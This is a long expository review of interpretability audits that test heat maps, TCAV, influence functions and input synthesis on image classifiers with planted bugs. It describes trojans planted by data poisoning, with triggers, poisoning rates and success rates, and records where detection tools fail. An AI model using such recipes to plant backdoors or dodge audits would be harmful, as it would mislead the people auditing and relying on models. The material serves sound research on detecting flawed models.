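These scores mean little without a baseline. For heat maps, Casper and colleagues used an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture without using the model. Adebayo and colleagues had a control group that saw only predictions. In *AuditBench*, an agent that could only chat with the models found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its runs, so a tool helps only if the agent succeeds more often with it.

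The baseline has to include everything the investigator could learn by asking the model. Zhong and colleagues point out that if a model will describe its rule on request, an apparent gain from an interpretability tool may come from better questioning. They gave every agent the same ten inputs and answers, and trained separate models to explain their rule truthfully, to explain nothing, or to confidently describe a false rule. They also proved that a tool can't improve even a perfect reasoner's predictions unless its output contains information about the model's next answer beyond the ten examples, the model's own explanation and the new input. Real investigators are not perfect reasoners, so a tool might still help them use the information they already have. An auditor would welcome that, although she might get the same help more easily from a better agent.

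## Heat maps tested against four kinds of bug

Adebayo and colleagues (2020) tested 15 heat map methods on image classifiers with four planted bugs: backgrounds that predicted the label, wrong labels in the training data, reset weights, and test images of a kind not in the training data. The methods calculate the importance of each part of an image in quite different ways, which explains much of what the tests found.

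### Computing a heat map

An image classifier gives each class a score. Let F(x) be the score for one class, such as "dog", when the input is picture x, and let xᵢ be the value of pixel i. The simplest heat map, the gradient map, shows how strongly the score responds to a slight change in each pixel:

map at pixel i = |∂F(x)/∂xᵢ|

Gradient maps tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the picture N times and averaging the gradients:

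map = (1/N) × Σₙ ∂F(x + noiseₙ)/∂x

Adebayo and colleagues averaged the gradients from 50 noisy copies of each picture. They also tested VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients instead.

A gradient can be zero even for a pixel that matters. Suppose the dog score rises as a pixel gets brighter but levels off at half brightness. If the pixel is at full brightness, a slight change makes no difference, although blacking it out would lower the score. The integrated gradients method handles this by starting from a baseline picture b, often all black, fading in the real picture, and adding up the gradients along the way:

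map at pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The sum now includes the stretch where the score was still rising. But with a black baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the map can't highlight a black mark however much the model relies on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to choices that researchers leave unstated, like the choice of baseline.

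LIME and SHAP don't need gradients. LIME divides the picture into segments, alters random selections of them, records the model's outputs, and fits a weighted sum to them. Each segment's weight is its importance score. SHAP works similarly, but its weights approximate Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players according to what each contributed.

The remaining methods modify back-propagation, the standard procedure for calculating gradients, by changing the rule it applies at each layer as it works backwards from the output. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero along the way. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Lapuschkin and colleagues used to find the horse tag, divides the output score among the units of the layer below according to their contributions, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. These methods often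 produce crisp outlines of objects, which look more convincing than a speckled gradient map.

### Measuring whether two maps look alike

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look. It compares the images patch by patch:

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + C₁)/(m₁² + m₂² + C₁) × (2s₁₂ + C₂)/(s₁² + s₂² + C₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average values of the two patches, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, s₁₂ is their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first fraction compares brightness and the second compares pattern. Identical images score 1 and unrelated patterns score close to 0. For example, random noise scored about 0.000003 against the maps in the background test.

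They also ranked the pixels of each map by importance and calculated the correlation between the rankings. The two measures can disagree because two maps may both trace the outline of a shoe but rank its pixels differently. In the published reviews from NeurIPS, the conference where the study appeared, one reviewer asked what to conclude when the measures disagree, and another thought SSIM was an ad hoc choice.

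### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In the first bug, a network had learned to tell birds from dogs by the sky or bamboo behind them. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps for 190 pictures with two masks representing the correct answer. The strict mask puts all the importance on the background. The relaxed mask weights the strict one by the heat map that the same method produces for the background alone.

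All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the relaxed mask, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heat maps can identify this bug. Against the strict mask, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but VarGrad scored 0.08 and a squared version of SmoothGrad scored 0.06. Switching from the relaxed mask to the strict one moved VarGrad from first place to second to last.

The relaxed mask makes a high score easier to get because it comes from the method under test. A high score shows that the background looks much the same on the map with or without an animal in front of it. It doesn't show that the background is bright *because* the model relies on it, and neither score uses a clean model for comparison.

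Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made that comparison with cats, dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained some networks on data where 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, some on data where half of each had it, and some on data without it. Only the first group could use the watermark to predict the label. Yet all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three groups. Across the first two groups, whether the test picture had the watermark explained 61% to 70% of the variation in that area's importance, and whether the network had learned to use the watermark explained 2% or 3%. An edge detector, which doesn't use the model, also highlighted the watermark.

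This weakens the 2020 result considerably, because a bright background might only mean that the background is striking. It also weakens any inference from a bright tag on a horse picture, although Lapuschkin and colleagues' cutting and pasting of the tag is separate evidence that still stands. However, Clark and colleagues ignored whether the importance was positive or negative, which discards information from some methods. Their watermark was an imperfect cue, so the networks also had reason to keep using the animal.

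Heat maps did better with a cruder bug. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on pictures of cars and cats, with a small white square in the corner of every car picture and no cat picture. On pictures with the square, the gradient map was brightest on the square 96% of the time. Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients to make a coarse map, peaked there 100% of the time. Maps from a network trained without the square rarely peaked there. On pictures *without* the square, the flawed network's maps still peaked in the empty corner 56% of the time for the gradient and 92% for Grad-CAM. These maps may well be correct, since the network could treat an empty corner as evidence of a cat.

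### Wrong labels

Adebayo and colleagues then trained a network on the bird-and-dog data with 10% of the labels flipped. For each mislabelled picture, they compared this network's heat map with the map from a network trained on the same picture with its correct label. The SSIM scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods, so an engineer looking at a map would have little chance of noticing the wrong label.

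This is not very surprising, because a heat map shows where in the picture the evidence lies, and a dog mislabelled as a bird is still in the same place. One of the NeurIPS reviewers argued that to find labelling errors, the researchers should have used the tools to explain the model's loss (the size of its error on an example) instead of its prediction.

Ranking training examples looked more promising. In a trial on 50 examples, Adebayo and colleagues found that a user would have to check 11% of the training set on average to find a mislabelled picture. They caution that this needs much more testing.

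### Reset weights and the sanity check

The third bug, the layer-by-layer weight reset, comes from an earlier paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). If a method produces the same map after the reset destroys the weights, the map can't be showing what the network learned.

In 2018 tests, resetting a network's weights changed its gradient and Grad-CAM maps but not its Guided Backpropagation maps. On the integrated gradients map, a bird's shape was still visible after several resets, so anyone judging by eye would have missed the change, but the signs of the scores were scrambled and the correlation between the signed rankings fell to zero almost at once. The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and thought an analyst could mistake the integrated gradients maps from these networks for legitimate ones.

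The 2020 study repeated the resets on another network, VGG-16, and tested more methods. Resetting the upper layers hardly changed the heat maps from Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet, one LRP variant and several other modified back-propagation methods.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explain why in *When Explanations Lie*. Many of these methods pass only positive relevance downwards, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. After many such multiplications, the result barely depends on where the relevance started. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. After three layers, relevance that all started on the left is split 50.4% to 49.6%, and relevance that all started on the right is split 49.6% to 50.4%. In a deep network, the map for "Persian cat" is therefore almost identical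 to the map for "King Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT was the only modified method they tested that avoided this, because its rule lets positive and negative relevance mix.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the sanity check is unfair because the usual test pictures contain one central object, which even an untrained network may pick out. They made pictures that paired, for example, an espresso with a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test because it highlighted the espresso in a trained network but both objects in an untrained one. This shows that the method responds to training, but not that it would reveal a fault confined to the upper layers.

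Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the scoring. If a method produces pure noise, the covariance s₁₂ between its maps before and after the reset is about zero, and so is their structural similarity (SSIM). A useless method would therefore get an excellent score, and speckled gradient maps benefit from the same effect. They also note that resetting the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, that region stays irrelevant whatever happens in the upper layers, so an accurate map should keep some of its structure after the reset.

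They also covered the areas that each method marked as important and measured how far the model's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did clearly better than the gradient on this test. But covering tests have problems too. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a model for finding security flaws in code. Deleting the 20% of words that a gradient map ranked highest lowered the model's score by 72%, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%.

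Binder and colleagues make a good case against ranking methods by how much their maps change. But a method that draws nearly the same map for a cat and a spaniel can't explain why the model chose one over the other. This problem persists in newer methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that SplitLRP's maps kept a similarity of about 0.99 or higher after the last three layers were reset.

A reset ruins the model's predictions, so an accuracy test would catch it immediately, without a heat map. Testing heat maps on resets is mainly useful for checking the heat maps themselves.

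### Pictures of the wrong kind

For the fourth bug, Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothes to a network trained on clothes and to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on everyday photographs, then compared the heat maps. The clothes network's maps often looked like those from the other networks, but for most methods the pixel rankings had almost no correlation. The first two columns below give the results for the background bug, and the last two compare the clothes network with the digit network.

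| Method | Background: strict mask (SSIM) | Background: relaxed mask (SSIM) | Clothes: visual similarity (SSIM) | Clothes: correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

An engineer who saw a neat outline of a shirt in a heat map might assume that the network recognised shirts, even though it had only learned digits. Software that compared the rankings would detect the difference, but it would need a second network trained on the right data, and an engineer who had one would hardly need the comparison. A NeurIPS reviewer also asked which class the maps were explaining, since a digit network has no class for shirts.

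### What 54 people did with the maps

The 2020 study also tested whether people could use the maps. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported some experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model, they saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breed and a heat map made with the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

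The normal model received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 for the three kinds of map. The spurious model had learned each breed against a particular background, such as beagles in a canyon, and its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said its maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. With integrated gradients, the spurious model's average rating was slightly higher than the normal model's (3.05 against 2.81), so participants got no useful warning from those maps.

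Participants rejected the other flawed models much more firmly. These were the model trained on random labels, which had medians of 1, 2 and 1, the model with a reset top layer, and the model that had to classify unfamiliar breeds. Participants rejected each mostly because it predicted the wrong breeds. The spurious model was a better test of the maps, because the test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so participants should have been able to learn little about the bug from the predictions.

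Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have encouraged people to rely on the predictions. Anyone who knows dogs can spot a pug mislabeled as a Saint Bernard without a heat map. An engineer who can't read X-rays couldn't check a diagnosis that way and might pay more attention to the map, but she would also be less able to tell whether it highlighted the right thing. A NeurIPS reviewer added that participants could choose only one reason, so someone who noticed both a wrong breed and a strange map would probably have cited the breed. The study also had no group that saw predictions without maps, so it can't show how much the maps contributed to the ratings of 2.

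### From one bug to the next

Guided Backpropagation did about as well as the gradient in the background test, scoring 0.82 against 0.83 on the relaxed mask, but it failed the reset test, which the gradient passed. The bugs have little in common that a heat map could show, since a background occupies part of the image, while a wrong label has no location in it and a reset weight is in the model.

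A hospital study gives a more practical example of a method that passed one test and failed another. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at a second American hospital and at two in Vietnam. Grad-CAM passed the reset test on both networks. The researchers then measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest and checked whether this could separate correct findings of disease from false ones. At the original hospital, this measure scored 0.48 for one network and 0.52 for the other, where 0.5 is guessing. The networks' own confidence scored 0.65 and 0.66.

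Adding the heat-map measure to confidence never improved the detection of errors by more than 0.011 at any site. For one network it made detection worse in Vietnam, because maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the first hospital but with fewer errors in Vietnam. These were ordinary mistakes that nobody had planted. Catching them one at a time is a different task from finding a hospital tag, but it is the task many hospitals would expect a heat map to do.

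Results may not carry over between types of network either. The 2020 experiments used convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining small neighbouring regions, whereas many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate every patch to the others. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks of both types and found that a method's rank on convolutional networks did not reliably predict its rank on transformers. Grad-CAM and a close relative scored best at locating objects on most of the networks when the correct location was defined as a rectangle drawn round the object. Much of their advantage came from this loose definition, as the researchers found when they used the object's exact outline instead.

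## Bugs the user does not already suspect

When Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps on the bird-and-dog network, they already knew that the background was the bug, and they scored each map on whether it highlighted the background. This tests whether a tool can confirm a suspicion. Similarly, an engineer who has heard that hospital tags cause trouble can make a heat map of a tagged X-ray and check whether it highlights the tag in the corner. Discovering a flaw is harder, because if she doesn't already suspect the tags, something in the tool's output has to lead her to them.

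An audit is meant to find flaws that nobody has listed, so it needs tools that can discover them. Tools that confirm a suspected flaw are also useful, but there is often an easier test, such as pasting a suspect tag onto other X-rays to see whether the model's predictions change.

Adebayo and colleagues built their 2022 study around this distinction. Published demonstrations, such as the LIME snow example, had suggested that explanations were good at exposing spurious signals, but user studies had found that people struggled to diagnose models with them. Adebayo and colleagues argued that the findings conflicted because in many of the successful cases someone had already known about or suspected the signal, as they themselves had in 2020.

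### What the user has to supply

The 2022 study tested heat maps, TCAV and influence functions. Each depends on a choice the user makes before seeing any explanation.

To make a heat map, the user chooses an image and the class to explain. If the model has learned that a tag on an X-ray means "pre-puberty", the user should choose a tagged X-ray and the pre-puberty class. Otherwise, the user has to notice something odd in maps of X-rays without tags.

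For TCAV, she chooses the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the method, which has three steps. The user collects examples of a concept, such as X-rays with a tag, and a set of random images. She runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains a simple linear classifier to separate them. The direction v that points from the random images towards the tagged ones then represents the concept. Finally, for each image x in a class, she calculates how the class score h would change if the activations f(x) moved slightly in that direction:

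S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. If moving towards "tag" raises the pre-puberty score for 90 of 100 pre-puberty X-rays, the TCAV score is 0.90. The size of each effect doesn't matter, so a tiny positive effect on every image would give a score of 1. Any set of images produces a direction, but that direction may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

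They also ran an early planted-bug test. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how reliable the captions were for each network, then removed the captions to see how much each network had depended on them. The TCAV scores for "caption" and "image" closely matched the results of this removal test. Fifty crowd workers who were shown heat maps picked the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison is a little unfair to heat maps, because nobody tested whether crowd workers could read the TCAV scores. In both cases the researchers had supplied the two candidates, and TCAV would not have produced a score for captions if nobody had thought to test them.

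Influence functions rank training examples, and here the user chooses the prediction to explain. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wanted to know how a prediction would change if a given training example had been absent. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so they estimate the answer from gradients. If L is the loss, or error, on an example, the influence of training example z on a test example t is

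I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last term shows which way z pushed the weights during training. H, a matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, accounts for how much the other examples limit that push. The first term converts the resulting shift in the weights into a change in the error on t. Removing z from n training examples changes that error by about −I/n. Suppose a model has a single weight, the gradient is 2 for z and 3 for t, H is 4, and there are 1,000 examples. Then I is −1.5, and removing z would raise the error on t by about 0.0015, so training on z had reduced that error. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, flip the sign so that a positive score marks an example that supports the prediction.

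Koh and Liang tested the method by planting a bug in the training data of a simple model that predicted which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. Only 24 of the 20,000 patients were children under ten, and three of those children had been readmitted. The researchers deleted 20 of the other 21, so that three of the four remaining children were readmissions, and the model began to misjudge many children in the test set. When they applied the method to one misjudged child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model's coefficients would not have revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

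This is a good result for debugging, but the debugging started from a wrong prediction about a child. The engineer with the arthritis model has no known error to start from, because the model's predictions look right.

Sometimes the user only needs to suspect that some labels are wrong, without knowing which ones. In another test, Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of emails marked as spam or non-spam, then ranked the emails by how much each one influenced the model's prediction for that same email. Checking emails in that order uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking at random or starting with the largest errors.

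### Hands, knees and dogs

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: estimating age group from hand X-rays (12,282 for training), grading arthritis from knee X-rays (5,778), and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they planted one of three signals in a single class: a tag with the letters MGH, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They trained a small network and a ResNet-50, and used the spurious score to confirm that each flawed model relied on its signal and that the clean models relied on none.

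For heat maps, they defined three measures, each of which compares two maps using structural similarity (SSIM). The figures below are for the tag in the hand X-rays.

| Measure | First map | Second map | A high score means | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Flawed model, tagged X-ray | Ideal map with all its weight on the tag | The tool shows the tag to a user who has a tagged X-ray | 0.65 | 0.81 |
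| Cause for concern | Flawed model, untagged X-ray | Clean model, same X-ray | The user gets no warning from untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Clean model, tagged X-ray | Flawed model, same X-ray | The clean model looks as though it relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.68 |

The name "cause for concern" is confusing because a high score means that the tool performed badly and the user would see no cause for concern.

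Guided Backpropagation was the best of the four heat map methods at showing a known tag but the worst on the other two measures. Its maps look much the same for the flawed and clean models, whether or not the X-ray has a tag, which is consistent with its failure in the reset test.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the *clean* model's gradient map of a tagged X-ray with the ideal map, which puts all the weight on the tag. It scored 0.56, nearly as high as the flawed model's 0.65, even though the clean model does not rely on the tag. For dogs, the clean model's gradient map scored higher than the flawed model's, 0.76 to 0.71. The researchers conclude that heat maps can confirm a visible signal that the user already suspects. But on the dog pictures, the gradient map could just as easily have confirmed a false suspicion.

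The heat maps failed to detect the blurred background even when the signal was known. On hand X-rays, the known-signal detection score fell to 0.21 for the gradient and 0.13 for Guided Backpropagation.

### Reading a score of 0.37

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heat maps don't reveal an unknown tag or stripe. The score for Guided Backpropagation supports this conclusion, but the gradient's score of 0.37 doesn't. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. The two models' gradient maps of the same untagged X-ray are therefore rather different, which ought to count as a possible warning.

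It probably wouldn't warn the engineer, though, because she has only one of the two maps. She sees speckles over a hand and can't know that a clean model would have produced different ones. If she had a clean model, she could give the hospital that one instead. Two clean models trained separately might also produce maps that differ this much, and the measure doesn't include that comparison. So the researchers' conclusion seems right for a user with a single model, but more because she has no second map to compare than because of the score.

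They also point out that the false-alarm scores are typically higher than the cause-for-concern scores, and infer that heat maps are more likely to raise a false alarm than to warn of a real defect. This doesn't follow, because a heat map can warn of a defect only when the cause-for-concern score is low. A tag is also conspicuous and may brighten any model's map, which would make two models' maps of a tagged X-ray more alike whatever the models had learned.

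Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested the measures themselves. They made an ideal heat map tool, which highlights exactly what each model uses, and a useless one, which outputs noise, and scored both on simple pictures of hearts and ovals. The ideal and useless tools got similar scores, with 1.000 and 0.965 on known-signal detection and 0.991 and 0.996 on cause for concern. Yet Adebayo and colleagues had found that two images of random noise score below 0.00023. Both results are possible because the constants in the SSIM formula push the score towards 1 when the values in both maps are small. A score of 0.37 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how the maps were prepared.

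Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean networks, gave the classifier explanations from 70 of each, and tested whether it could tell which of the remaining networks were flawed. Guessing would score 0.5. When the signal was a small square and the explanations were integrated gradients maps of three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was right every time. It was right even for pictures from unrelated classes with no square in them, where the researchers could see no sign of the flaw in the maps. For the same kind of picture in a set of flat shapes, it scored only 0.59.

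Heat maps of untagged pictures can therefore contain information about the flaw that people miss. But the classifier was trained on 140 networks labelled as flawed or clean, and all the flawed ones had the same flaw. Anyone who could assemble that collection would already know which flaw to look for.

### Asking about the wrong concepts

A user applying TCAV to the hand X-rays would naturally test medical concepts. Adebayo and colleagues had a radiologist mark six regions that doctors examine to judge age, including the wrist and the finger joints. Using a statistical test, they found no difference between the flawed and clean models' scores for these concepts. A difference did appear when they added the tag or the stripes as a concept, but not when they added the blur.

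Finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists, especially with only six concepts. Still, there is little apparent reason for a model's reliance on a tag to affect its score for "wrist". TCAV did better than heat maps on false alarms, since it did not indicate that the clean models relied on the planted signals.

Influence functions gave a similar result. When the researchers started from a tagged X-ray, more of the top-ranked training examples had tags for flawed models than for normal ones. To find the flaw this way, a user would have to choose a tagged X-ray and then notice the tags in the training examples. A common check on these rankings could mislead her. It measures the fraction of top-ranked examples in the same class as the test image, and a high fraction is supposed to be reassuring. The fraction was higher for the flawed models because all the tagged examples were in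 one class.

Adebayo and colleagues calculated these influences on linear models they had trained to imitate the deep networks, because the formula assumes a bowl-shaped loss and its estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the deep networks' outputs, so the two could still differ in what they rely on.

### 200 people rate a dog classifier

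The researchers also tested whether people could use the explanations. They asked 200 participants to rate a dog-breed classifier on the same scale as in 2020, where 5 is the most favourable. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only the informed group knew about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions or, as a control, only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

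| Explanation | Uninformed, clean model | Uninformed, flawed model | Informed, clean model | Informed, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No tool led uninformed participants to reject the flawed model. All three lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, which Adebayo and colleagues mark as statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale. Participants using influence functions also gave the clean model a 3, so they were more doubtful in general. SmoothGrad and TCAV users rated the flawed model one point below the clean one. This is a weak warning, but the researchers' conclusion that none of the methods was effective may be slightly too harsh.

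Among the informed participants, who knew that there might be something to find, only those with TCAV rejected the flawed model. Their median rating was 2, against 4 in the control group. Participants with heat maps did not reject it. The informed control group rated the flawed model above the clean one, so a one-point difference between medians may not mean much, but a two-point difference is harder to dismiss.

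The study measures how people react to explanations they are given. An auditor with a faint doubt could investigate further by choosing new pictures or editing them, and wouldn't have to decide based on a first impression. A drop from 4 to 3 might be enough for her to start looking, as long as the tool didn't cause the same drop for every sound model.

### One suspect and twelve normal models

Denain and Steinhardt had normal networks to compare against, which the engineer lacks. They trained 12 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, varying only the random starting point. They also gathered 24 anomalous networks and tested whether a tool's pictures of each one stood out from its pictures of the normal networks.

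They tested four heat map methods and Caricatures, an input synthesis method that generates an image to show what one layer responds to in a given photograph. For each photograph they calculated an anomaly score:

A = (average distance from the suspect's picture to the 12 normal pictures) / (average distance among the normal pictures)

The distance comes from a neural network whose judgements of visual similarity roughly match people's. If the normal networks' pictures are 0.2 apart on average and the suspect's picture is 0.3 from them, A is 1.5. Dividing by the normal variation solves the problem with the cause-for-concern measure because it accounts for how much two normal networks would differ anyway. A tool detects an anomalous network if that network's average score over 50 ordinary photographs is higher than every normal network's.

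Ten of the anomalies were stark. These networks were trained on noisy, restyled or deliberately misleading images, and most were noticeably less accurate on ordinary photographs. The other 14 anomalies were subtle. Six networks had trojans, four were trained on photographs with the class number printed in the corner of some or all of them, three were trained without any images of one class, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces. The table shows how many networks each method detected.

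| Method | Stark (10) | Trojan (6) | Printed number (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The tools were most reliable on stark anomalies, most of which an accuracy test would have caught anyway. No method did well on every kind of subtle anomaly. Integrated gradients found every network trained with printed numbers but only one with a trojan, and Caricatures did nearly the opposite. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of flaw to expect can't know which of the two to use, although she could run both.

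Integrated gradients' result of four out of four is still the best evidence that a heat map can reveal a spurious signal using pictures that don't contain it. The result agrees with Cardozo and colleagues' finding, and obtaining it required 12 clean networks but no labelled examples of the flaw.

The failures on missing classes are weaker evidence against the tools than they might seem. Fifty random photographs have only about a 5% chance of including one from a given class, and the network may work almost normally on photographs from other classes. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that dropping a class has little effect on what the network learns, since most features are useful for many classes. The flaw is also easy to find without any interpretability tool, because a table of accuracy by class would show zero for the missing class.

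The second test was whether a tool could pick out the photographs that make a network misbehave. It mixed 40 normal photographs with 40 that trigger the anomaly and measured how often a triggering photograph had a higher anomaly score than a normal one. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. All four heat map methods did this almost perfectly for trojans, with rates from 0.94 to 1.00. But across all methods and anomalies, 54% of the rates were between 0.4 and 0.6, which is indistinguishable from guessing. For the missing classes, only two of 33 rates exceeded 0.7.

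In the trojan tests, integrated gradients was better at confirming a suspected bug than at discovering an unknown one. It detected one of the six trojan networks from ordinary photographs, but it scored 0.94 or better on all six at separating photographs with the trigger from those without it. Its heat map responds to the trigger, but somebody must first supply a picture that contains it.

Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy, so they treat failures as stronger evidence than successes. The normal networks were nearly identical, whereas real models differ in design and training, and half of the trojans were planted by contaminating 30% to 50% of the training data. Denain and Steinhardt also doubt that the approach would work on a large new model, because it would look unusual beside any set of older models, mostly for harmless reasons, and nobody has a dozen clean copies to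 compare it with.

### Letting software propose the suspicion

Software might suggest the right concept when users can't think of it. Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, a version of TCAV that cuts pictures into segments, groups similar segments and treats each group as a concept. It separated the hospital tag from its surroundings in only 25% of the examples they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

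Chen, Li and Peng (2026) made a more ambitious attempt with vision transformers in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They trained a second network, related to a sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's calculations using features that people can label. From this network's weights, they read how strongly each feature feeds into later ones. To find possible shortcuts, they compared the strength of these links with how often the linked features occur together. The links seem to affect the model's predictions. In CLIP, a widely used image model, neutralising the ten concepts with the strongest links for a class cut average accuracy from 0.60 to 0.22, while neutralising random concepts did not lower it.

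Chen and colleagues believe they are the first to try to uncover spurious correlations without knowledge of the subject, although Lapuschkin and colleagues' software, which flagged the aeroplane padding in 2019, served a similar purpose. With Chen and colleagues' method, a person still has to decide that snow has no bearing on the question, because a strong link from "snow" to "wolf" looks like any other link. The method also weights each link by how often both features are active in a set of pictures, so a feature for a hospital tag is likely to drop out if none of those pictures has one.

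*UNMASK* (2026) looks for candidate bugs in the training data instead of the model. A language model reads batches of training texts with the labels removed and proposes surface patterns that recur but aren't needed for the task. It writes each pattern as a small test that a program can run on any text. A second language model then edits texts so that the researchers can check whether the classifier depends on the pattern. The auditor needs access to the training texts, but she doesn't have to think of the patterns herself, and she can check each one using only the classifier's answers.

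## Generating images to find planted triggers

A heat map can't show a trigger that is missing from the auditor's photographs. For example, if a network labels any photograph with a fork in it as a cicada, an auditor whose photographs contain no forks won't find the trigger by making heat maps of them all.

Input synthesis constructs an image that the network classifies as "cicada", so it doesn't need such a photograph. If the network associates forks with cicadas, something like a fork may appear in the image. Casper and colleagues (2023) tested how often people could recognise a planted trigger in images made this way.

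### Twelve trojans in one network

Researchers planted 12 trojans of three types in a ResNet-50 by altering or relabelling a small share of the pictures in ImageNet, then fine-tuning the network for two passes through the dataset.

| Type | Triggers | How they planted each one | Share of test images on which it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | Pasted the patch at a random place on 1 in 3,000 pictures and changed the label | 92–98% |
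| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | Redrew 1 in 3,000 pictures in the style of another image and changed the label | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | Used a detector to find pictures with the object and relabelled about 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans work on any image, and the rest work only on images of one class. For example, a green star makes the network mistake a wallet for an orangutan. Casper and colleagues think the natural-feature trojans may be the most realistic, because ordinary networks also learn such associations, like the one between forks and food.

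Planting the triggers lowered the network's accuracy on clean pictures by 2.9 percentage points. An auditor who also had the original network could notice a drop of that size, but it wouldn't lead her to suspect forks or cicadas.

### Heat maps of pictures that contain the trigger

Before testing synthesis, Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that already contained the patch, which a real auditor may not have. They made heat maps of 100 such pictures for the ResNet-50 and for a second network, VGG-19. They calculated the correlation between each map and a mask with the value 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else.

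Only six of the methods beat an edge detector on average, mostly by a modest amount. Occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how much the network's score changes, was the only one that beat it consistently. Four of the others also work by altering the picture and observing the output, so five of the six needed hardly any access to the network's internals. The sixth was the plain gradient map, the only one of the ten gradient methods to beat the edge detector.

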